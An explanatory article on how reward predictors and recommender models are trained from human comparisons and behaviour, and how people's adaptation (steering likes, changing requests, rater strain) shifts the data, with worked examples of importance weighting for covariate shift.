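# Learning reward predictors when people adapt to the system

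## What is a reward predictor, and what changes when people adapt to it?

A reward predictor is a model that estimates how good an outcome is, using data about what people choose, rate or do. Engineers use one when they cannot write their goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody has a good equation for that in terms of the robot's sensors, but people can recognise a good attempt. The paper's method fits a reward function to people's judgments and trains an agent to score well on it. People who work on language models call a reward predictor a reward model. The feeds of video, music and shopping sites use closely related models that learn from clicks, likes and viewing time.

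A predictor starts to matter once a system acts on it. The rule that picks the system's outputs is its policy, which may show whatever scores highest or may be a large neural network trained to earn high scores. The people whose behaviour or judgments supply the data (participants, for short) can respond to what the policy does. They may ask for other things, give feedback to influence what the system does next, or come to like what they used to skip. The policy also changes what they judge. So the next batch of data can differ from the one the predictor learned from, and its estimates may become less accurate.

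### Learning from comparisons

The standard recipe starts with pairs. A person sees outcomes a and b and picks one, and the predictor has to find a score r for each outcome that makes the picks unsurprising. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the two:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model expects people to pick a about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

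Training fits the scores by minimising the log loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all recorded comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks a and 1.31 if the person picks b. Surprising picks also move the scores further, because the size of the gradient on the score difference is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the rejected option, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

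For language models, the outcomes are answers to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual predictor as a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number for each prompt and answer. Christiano and colleagues used video clips one or two seconds long and added up the predicted reward over each clip before comparing them. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better.

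The formula makes fairly strict assumptions for convenience. If people prefer a to b by 3 to 1, and b to c by 2 to 1, it implies that they prefer a to c by exactly 6 to 1. It also rules out cycles in which most people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Real choices need not follow these rules, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The scores also have no natural zero. A high score means that people would probably choose this output over a lower-scoring one, but it doesn't show whether they like either one much.

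### Learning from behaviour

Most services have logs of what people do rather than answers from people asked to compare two things. For example, a music service might record how long each listener stays with each song and whether they press "like", then train a predictor of enjoyment on those records. Some real systems are similar. At Spotify, Tomasi, Ciosek and colleagues (2023) trained a playlist policy inside a simulator whose models of listeners came from streaming data (*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*).

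Predicting likes is a simple classification problem. The label y is 1 if the listener pressed the button and 0 otherwise, the predictor outputs a probability p, and the loss is −log p for a like and −log(1 − p) for its absence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a predictor for Meta's chatbot, where a user can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. As a result, the predictor's raw probabilities are far above the real rate unless corrected, and are better used to rank responses. The team describes hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction and doesn't claim to measure satisfaction itself. Users often left a heart to close a conversation warmly, and seldom gave one to a refusal, even a justified one.

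Time spent is a denser signal, since every play produces a number. It has largely replaced clicks on video apps that start the next clip automatically, a setting in which *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls clicks a misleading proxy for satisfaction. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) describes an older method, a logistic regression on clicks that weights each clicked video in proportion to its watch time and gives each unclicked video a weight of one. Raw time is flawed because a nine-minute song can collect more of it than a three-minute song that the listener loves. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) address this by ranking each watch time against the times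 typical for similar users and similar videos, then training on that rank.

Some services predict behaviour directly instead of predicting enjoyment. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the feed algorithm that X published in January 2026 ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement. Whether that is good enough depends on how closely people's behaviour reflects what they value, and it can become a less accurate reflection when they adapt to the system.

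### Which part of the data moves, and what moved it

Write x for the input and y for the feedback. For the music service, x is the listener, the situation and the song, and y is the like and the listening time. For a language model's comparisons, x is the prompt with its two answers and y is the choice. The data then follow a joint distribution that splits in two:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The first term is how often each input occurs. The second is how people respond to a given input, which is what the predictor is trained to predict.

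Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts on two social platforms, where a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either one but the mix of posts differs. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. Formal definitions usually hold P(x) fixed to separate the two kinds of shift, but in practice both distributions often change together. Covariate shift would not harm a predictor that had P(y|x) exactly right for every input, but real predictors are accurate mostly where they had plenty of data, so a new mix of inputs can expose existing errors. Concept shift is worse because the relation the predictor learned is out of date. For this reason, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) rates it as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to.

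A second distinction is whether the deployed system causes the shift. Exogenous shift would have happened without the system, while performative shift (some papers say endogenous) happens because of it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into supervised machine learning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for shift that a learning system causes, and includes changes in who the users are. For example, a feed that drives some people away changes its own P(x).

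The two distinctions are independent. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give hospital examples. An ageing population is an exogenous change. A triage system that alters which patients arrive, and when, causes a performative covariate shift, because symptoms still indicate the same conditions. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted, and so prompts care that keeps them out of hospital, causes a performative concept shift, because patients with the same features now have a different outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that research on strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a better decision, mostly limits the effect to P(x). The paper then considers models that also change P(y|x). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, also allow the effect to appear in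 features or labels. In their example, which is similar to the music service, a site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

Whether a change counts as "concept shift" depends partly on which inputs are recorded. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bank whose model predicts that certain customers will default. The bank charges them more interest, which makes them more likely to default. If the model's only inputs are income and payment history, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. If the bank adds the interest rate to the inputs, that relation may turn out to have stayed the same, with only the mix of rates changing. A music service has the same problem if it does not record whether someone is at the gym or in bed. When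 more listeners take up running, their response to slow songs seems to change, even though each of them feels the same as before about slow songs at bedtime.

### Four events in the music service

It helps to split the input further. Let c be the request (who is listening, when, and what they asked for) and s the song that the service plays in response. Then

P(x, y) = P(c) · π(s|c) · P(y|c, s)

where π is the policy, written as the probability that it plays song s after request c. The first two factors together make up P(x). Four different events can now change the data.

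| Event | Term that moves | Enjoyment of a given song |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners request different songs | P(x), through P(c) | Same |
| Listeners press "like" differently, to steer the service | P(y\|x) | Same |
| Listeners' tastes change | P(y\|x) | Different |
| The service plays different songs | P(x), through π(s\|c) | Same |

The first event might begin when listeners find that the service is good at music for studying and ask for more of it, while responding to each song as they did before. In the last event, the listeners stay the same, but an engineer deploys a new policy that answers the same requests with longer and quieter tracks. Both are covariate shift, and both can leave the predictor scoring songs on which it has little data. The service chose π, so it can record the probability of playing each song, but it can only estimate P(c) from the requests that arrive.

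In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used their own music player to study steering, and found that listeners do it. In their model, a naive listener responds to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic listener chooses responses to maximise total enjoyment over the whole series of songs, given a belief about how current responses affect later recommendations. The two behave identically when there is only one song, but differ when there are many. Someone may ignore a guilty pleasure for fear of getting too many similar recommendations, or "heart" a dull video because its maker is usually good. This is strategic feedback, which people choose in order to influence what the system does later, while their underlying preferences stay the same.

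Steering and a change of taste can look the same in the logs. Suppose listeners enjoy 60 of every 100 jazz tracks they hear, and press "like" on half of those they enjoy and none of the rest. The like rate is then 30%. A month later it is 45%. Listeners may have learned that likes bring more jazz, and now press "like" on three-quarters of the tracks they enjoy (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45). Or they may have grown fonder of jazz and now enjoy 90 of every 100 tracks, while still pressing "like" on half of those (0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45). A predictor trained on the likes will fit both cases equally well, even though the correct estimate of enjoyment is 60% in the first and 90% in the second.

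In symbols, with u for whether the listener enjoyed the song,

P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|u, x) P(u|x)

Steering changes the first factor in the sum, how people report a given level of enjoyment, while a change of taste alters the second. The log doesn't record u, so it shows only the total. Cen and colleagues make the same point about platforms, which can't easily separate what a user thinks of a song from what the user thinks of the algorithm. The difference matters if a service's goal is enjoyment, but not if it is only to forecast likes.

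Listening time offers a partial check. Sitting through a dull song is unpleasant, while pressing a button need not be, so a rise in likes with no rise in listening would hint that listeners are using likes to steer their recommendations. But a listener who believes the service tracks listening time can leave a song playing without listening to it.

Most of these events can have either kind of cause. Requests for carols in December are exogenous, and so is a new taste picked up from a film, but a taste that grew because the service kept playing the same genre is performative. A record company that withdraws its catalogue changes what the service plays, independently of the predictor. Steering is different because it would be pointless if nothing learned from the likes. But it also depends on what listeners believe about the algorithm, and they may be wrong. A newspaper article about how the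 service uses likes could change the data overnight even if the predictor and the policy did not change, and neither label fits this case well.

### The loop of deployment, data and retraining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward predictor to train a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward predictor to the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the predictor scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the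 model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The last two steps can repeat. Developers collect fresh comparisons on the current best policy, fit a new predictor to them and train a new policy against it, although Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the earlier, imitation-trained models. Christiano and colleagues had earlier run the cycle continuously, refitting the predictor while the agent acted and people compared clips of its behavior. Each repetition changes P(x) by design, even if the contractors' judgment stays the same, because the new policy writes new answers for people to compare.

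How much people's adaptation affects a reward predictor depends on who supplies the prompts and who judges the responses. For InstructGPT, most of the prompts came from customers, who saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on their data, while the contractors judged the responses. Customers who changed their habits could therefore change the prompts, but P(y|x) described the contractors' judgments, and the contractors had little to gain from steering a product through their rankings. In Han and colleagues' work, the users who talked to Meta's chatbot also gave the hearts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that also used feedback from users, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal. When the same people write the prompts, judge the responses and use the resulting system, all four events from the music service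 can happen at once.

The usual response to a shift is to retrain the predictor on data gathered under the current version. When the shift is performative, deploying the retrained version causes another shift. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that developers may soon need to retrain again, and that the model in use fits poorly until they do. Theorists use a distribution map, D(θ), to describe the data that follow the deployment of a model with parameters θ, and ask whether repeated retraining ever settles. It might not for the jazz listeners who were steering, because they chose how often to press "like" to suit the old service. Once a retrained predictor responds to the extra likes with more jazz than they wanted, they have a reason to press "like" less often, and the data change again.

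## How much do people adapt in experiments?

Cen and colleagues measured steering by playing songs at random in their own music player and changing only what they told people about the algorithm. On a live service, a new algorithm usually changes the songs as well.

### Steering a music player

In symbols, let y_t be a listener's response to song s_t at step t, and U(s, y) the enjoyment that comes from responding to s with y. A naive listener chooses

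y_t = argmax_y U(s_t, y)

while a strategic listener chooses a rule for responding that maximises

E[U(s_1, y_1) + U(s_2, y_2) + … + U(s_T, y_T)]

where the expectation E reflects the listener's beliefs about the algorithm. Beliefs about the algorithm and the number of steps T should therefore affect strategic listeners but not naive ones. The experiment varied both.

The team recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. In two five-minute sessions, participants could like, dislike, skip and restart songs. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, which in effect gave them a longer T. The other half believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that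 it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest heard nothing new.

People who had heard about likes pressed "like" or "dislike" on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard about listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. Compared with people who heard nothing new, the first group rated 2.9 more songs and the second 3.0 fewer. The promise of recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 clicks on other controls. People who skip quickly hear more songs in five minutes and so can rate more of them, but the team reached the same conclusions using the share of songs that people rated.

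The effects on listening time were less clear. The promise of recommendations lowered the logarithm of average time per song by 0.2, a cut of roughly 18% if the logarithm is natural. The messages about the algorithm didn't significantly change the average. People whose message mentioned listening time varied it more from song to song, as they would if they were using it as a signal, and people whose message mentioned likes varied it less. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

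Cen and colleagues argue that "experimenter demand", where participants do what they think the researchers want, can't be the main explanation. Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess what the study was comparing. The promise of recommendations increased clicks on controls that no instruction mentioned. People told about listening time used the like button less, although their message didn't mention likes. The promise made people under 35 mostly skip faster and older people mostly press more buttons, though only the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

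The argument about the like button is weaker than the others, since a participant who wants to please the researchers might infer from a message about listening time that likes now matter less. The promise may instead have had its effect because people who expect recommendations take more interest in the task and click more on everything. Interest alone would not explain why one message raised likes and the other lowered them. But if people were planning for better recommendations, the messages should have had a larger effect on those who expected some, and the team found no strong evidence of this. The team suggests that people already assume likes are the best way to influence an algorithm, and so use them more whatever the message says.

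A survey afterwards asked whether participants ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them outside the experiment. About 47% clearly described steering, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in the hope of hearing similar bands. The 47% figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the question gave examples of steering that may have encouraged people to say yes.

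Because the experiment randomized both the songs and the messages, it is good evidence that people report the same enjoyment differently when their beliefs about the algorithm differ. It can't show how common this is on a real service, where nobody explains the algorithm and people have to work it out over months. Participants also couldn't find out whether steering worked and stop if it didn't, since the songs never changed in response to what they did. The results are averages, so they don't show how many people steered.

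People will also change their behaviour to teach an AI when they have nothing to gain directly. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. Participants who knew their answers would train an AI to make proposals changed those answers to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit directly. The five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

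In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals instead. Those who would later make the proposals had a financial reason to teach it to accept low offers, and accepting an offer also paid more immediately than rejecting it. They still tended to reject unfair offers, which the researchers attribute to intuition rather than calculation. This is a problem for any method that assumes people choose their feedback to maximise their own reward.

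### Training raters to fit the predictor

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed people's feedback on purpose. A predictor that learns from comparisons has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into a choice. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people favour the clip with more total reward, a rule known as partial return. An alternative is regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best ones available:

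regret = Σ_t (V*_t − Q*_t)

Here V*_t is the most reward obtainable from the situation at step t, and Q*_t is the most obtainable after the action taken. The paper illustrates the difference between partial return and regret with a lottery. Winning has a higher partial return than losing, but under regret, buying the ticket was a mistake whether or not it wins.

Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They first learned the scoring, which included −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the destination. Since the researchers had set these values, any difference between groups should come mainly from how people used them to choose.

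Some participants saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen while choosing. Choices in both the partial-return group (39 people) and the regret group (43 people) fitted the intended rule significantly better than those of the 42 controls. Showing these values wouldn't work in practice, because it requires the reward function that the predictor is supposed to discover. Teaching people a rule also worked, with ten people per group. When people learned the rule in one game and then judged another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a new game tired people.

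The last method changed only the question, and each group had nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with the regret rule.

These groups are small, and the significance tests appear to treat each comparison as a separate observation, although one person could supply 50 of them. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than the p-values. Better agreement with the assumed rule usually led to better learned rewards. In the original game, however, people trained in partial return followed the rule more closely than the controls, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Still, a developer who rewrites the instructions halfway through a project could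 cause concept shift in the labels even if the raters' values have not changed.

### Raters under strain: an untested hypothesis

Raters' working conditions might also change their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under sustained stress come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and delay practical advice. They have no direct evidence that this has happened to RLHF raters, and the reports of psychological strain they cite come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material.

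Their argument is that such an effect, if it exists, would not average out. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater prefers the comforting answer in normal conditions, δ the change in that probability under strain, and f the fraction of labels that strained raters produce. The predictor then learns from

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

With p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the probability rises to 0.53. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this exactly gives the comforting answer a score advantage of log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. Training a policy on those scores can enlarge the effect. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 if λ is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or δ.

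Hiring more raters would not remove the shift, and it might not improve precision much if they share the same working conditions. For example, with clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation should grow with exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require rating histories that only companies hold. The other predictions concern the output of trained models, such as a comforting style that appears in answers about grief but not in answers to factual questions. Such output can't establish the cause, because a company might have chosen that style deliberately. Labels that stay stable over time would be evidence against the hypothesis, provided researchers account for topic, model version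 and changes to the instructions.

Strain on raters from low pay or long hours would be an exogenous cause of the shift, but strain from distressing material that the AI system itself produced for them to judge would make the shift performative.

### Rewriting prompts for a better image model

People also change their requests. In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2024) asked participants to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. They recruited 2,059 people and analysed data from 1,893. Each person saw one of 15 targets and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Participants received $4, and the top fifth earned an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts, without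 telling them which they had. They then generated ten images from each prompt and used a neural network, CLIP, to measure how similar the images were to the target.

People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting got closer to the target, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale or about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, the researchers later ran the prompts from each group through both models. Let Q(m, w) be the average similarity when model m receives prompts that people wrote while using model w. The total gain then splits into two parts:

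Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

The first bracket is the gain from giving the old prompts to the better model, and the second is the further gain from prompts written with the better model. These gains were 0.0084 and 0.0079, so adaptation accounted for about half the improvement. The estimate for adaptation is less certain (p = 0.024) than the one for the model (p < 10⁻⁸). Prompts written for DALL-E 3 had no significant benefit when used on DALL-E 2.

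DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap grew over successive attempts. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, which suggests the extra words were description rather than padding. Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 didn't replace this adaptation and reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%, often because it added irrelevant details or subtly changed what the participant had asked for.

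This is covariate shift with a known cause, because only the model differed between the groups and the scoring formula was fixed. But nobody experienced an upgrade, since each person used only one of the two models, for one session. Participants also had a visible target and a cash bonus, which gave them more reason to experiment than ordinary users have.

### Chatbot users outside the laboratory

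Records of ordinary use suggest that individuals change rather little. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, mostly because new users with different habits joined. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex, while changes across the whole population were about three times larger. This change is covariate shift for a reward predictor, even if no single user adapts. We can't tell from the logs whether improvements to Copilot attracted the new users or they would have arrived anyway.

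The adaptation that does occur seems to come early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users who shared their data in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions, though they kept bringing new tasks. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they experimented with their phrasing again, but they chose when to move, so something other than the model may have prompted the experimenting. The researchers also identified people by internet address, which is unreliable. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, so the results may not apply to lighter users.

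Timing could help reconcile these results with the image experiment. Jahani and colleagues observed people's first attempts with an unfamiliar model, which is when Zhu and colleagues also found the most exploration. If this pattern is general, a predictor most needs fresh data on requests just after a launch or a major upgrade.

Larger changes appear over longer periods. Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 in *How To Do Things With Prompts*. The share that left the requested action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points, perhaps because people had come to expect ChatGPT to work out what they meant. People wrote longer descriptions for better image models but may have spelled out less for better chatbots, so there is no general rule that people write more for a more capable system. However, different people may have written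 the 2023 and 2025 prompts.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used complete chat histories donated by 300 people, covering December 2022 to January 2026. Their topics became more varied and more sensitive, with health topics up 33% and mental health topics up 19% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. People can also adapt within a single conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that users' wording moves towards the chatbot's at rates broadly similar to those in conversations between two people.

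Even a change in writing style can affect a model trained on older data. Companies often build customer-service chatbots from transcripts of customers talking to human staff, but customers write differently to a chatbot. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that training a classifier that identifies what a customer wants on more varied styles substantially improved its accuracy on messages to chatbots. A reward predictor is a different kind of model, but one trained on only one style of request could have the same weakness.

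### Did anyone's preferences change?

The chatbot studies measure what people write rather than how they rate the answers, so they are evidence about P(x) but don't show whether P(y|x) changed too.

| Source | What changed | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Jahani and colleagues | Prompts for a better image model | Covariate shift |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Mix of tasks, mainly through new users | Covariate shift |
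| Zhu and colleagues | Phrasing, mostly in early sessions | Covariate shift |
| Cen and colleagues | Likes, skips and listening time | Changed feedback |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Comparisons, with the scoring fixed | Changed feedback |
| Treiman and colleagues | Responses to offers of money | Changed feedback, possibly preferences |
| Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk | Labels from strained raters | Hypothesis only |

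None of this work clearly shows a change in underlying preferences. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions, found it more useful, and volunteered more about themselves. Someone who feels closer to a chatbot might enjoy the same answer more, but the rise in closeness doesn't establish that. The study also makes no causal claim about closeness and disclosure.

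The best candidate is a second round of the ultimatum game. Treiman and colleagues invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept responding as they had during training. The researchers call this a habit, but people who had come to care more about fairness might behave the same way, just as steering the system and a change of taste can produce the same likes. If it is only a habit, a predictor trained on the second round will overestimate how much these people value fairness.

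## Can old feedback be reweighted when only the inputs change?

If people change their requests but would still judge any given answer the same way, the old labels are still correct but appear in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by counting some old labels more than others.

Write p_old(x) and p_new(x) for the probability of input x before and after the shift, and ℓ(x, y) for the predictor's loss on one example. Multiplying and dividing by p_old(x) gives

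E_new[ℓ] = Σ p_new(x) P(y|x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ p_old(x) P(y|x) · w(x) ℓ(x, y) = E_old[w ℓ], with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. A developer who has only old labels can estimate the loss on the new inputs by multiplying each example's loss by its weight, and can train the predictor to minimise this weighted loss. The method requires P(y|x) to be the same before and after. It also requires every input that occurs in the new data to have had some chance of occurring in the old data, because otherwise the ratio divides by zero. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when the method helps, and notes that survey statisticians already used the same weighting.

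### An example with short and long requests

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels, each comparing a detailed answer with a brief one. Of these, 800 concern short requests, where people prefer the detailed answer 30% of the time, and 200 concern long requests, where they prefer it 80% of the time. Users then change their habits, so 40% of requests are short and 60% are long. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for short requests and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for long ones.

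A predictor that ignores the length of the request can learn only one overall probability that people prefer the detailed answer. Without weights, that probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40, which puts the detailed answer about 0.41 points below the brief one in the Bradley-Terry model. With weights, it is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60, which puts the detailed answer about 0.41 points above. So the weights would switch a policy trained on this predictor from brief answers to detailed ones.

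A predictor that takes length into account learns 30% for short requests and 80% for long ones, however many there are of each, so weighting does not change what it learns.

Shimodaira proved in general that, with plenty of data, the density ratio is the best weight if the model can't represent the true relation, and equal weights are best if it can. The weights matter in the first case because the model learns the closest approximation it can represent, and the weights determine which inputs count most in measuring closeness. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extended this result to much more flexible models. For models that can represent the true relation, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary training needs fewer labels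 than weighted training.

A modern reward predictor may not need weights if it is a large neural network, because such networks can represent a great deal. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, give the standard reply that a very complex model needs a lot of data. With few labels, developers have to restrict the model, and a restricted model is more likely to be wrong in ways that weights can help with.

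Weights are also useful for testing. A predictor that gets 90% of short-request comparisons right and 60% of long ones scores 84% on held-out data from the old mix, but would score 72% on the new one. Weighting the held-out examples gives the 72% figure without new labels.

### How much data the weights use up

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it depends more on fewer labels. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

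ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the weights add up to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000, and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so the shift halves the effective amount of data even though the developer discarded none of it. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the effective sample size equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. If only 10 of the 1,000 old requests had been long, each of those 10 would have a weight of 60 and the effective sample size would be about 28.

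The formula is an approximation. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) gives the underlying definition, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance of an estimate from fresh data. For the overall preference of 0.60, that definition gives about 570 rather than 500. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) finds the formula's assumptions unrealistic even in toy examples, so its result is better treated as a warning than as an exact count.

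Developers can accept some bias in return for less noise. Shimodaira's flattened weights are w^η, with η between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). Relative weights, from Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, compare the new distribution with a mixture of new and old:

w_α(x) = p_new(x) / (α p_new(x) + (1 − α) p_old(x))

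This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, whereas the ordinary ratio can grow without limit even when both distributions are bell curves. Here is what each choice does in the example.

| Weights | Short | Long | Learned preference for detail | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1,000 |
| Full | 0.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 500 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 832 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 0.53 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 576 |

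According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best exponent depends on how large the shift is, how extreme the largest ratios are, how well the developer has estimated them, how noisy the labels are and how wrong the model is. Most of these are unknown in practice.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled requests

So far we have assumed that the new distribution is known. A company whose users change their requests has to estimate it, but can do so from the requests alone, without anyone judging answers. Sugiyama and colleagues recommend estimating the ratio directly instead of estimating p_old and p_new separately and dividing, because densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions.

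One simple way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2020), in *DDPG++*, used it to weight a simulated robot's past experience. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, the weight is the odds that the classifier gives to "new":

w(x) = P(new | x) / P(old | x)

A sample of 1,000 old requests and 1,000 new ones from the example contains 800 long requests, of which 600 are new. A good classifier therefore gives a long request a 75% chance of being new. The odds are 3 to 1, which is the correct weight. For text, though, a classifier may pick up on details unrelated to how people judge answers, such as the name of a recently released film. It will then assign extreme weights and waste labels that are still good.

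People's habits may also keep changing while the company collects its sample. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, consider a stream in which each round may bring only one unlabelled input. Estimating the ratio from the latest round alone is too noisy, while using the whole history includes outdated inputs. Their method, Accous, runs several estimators at once on stretches of history of different lengths (1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on) and gives more influence to those that have performed well. It then retrains the predictor on the original labels with the latest weights.

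They prove that the average excess loss over T rounds, compared with the best available model in each round, is at most of the order of

N₀^(−1/2) + max(T^(−1/3) V^(1/3), T^(−1/2))

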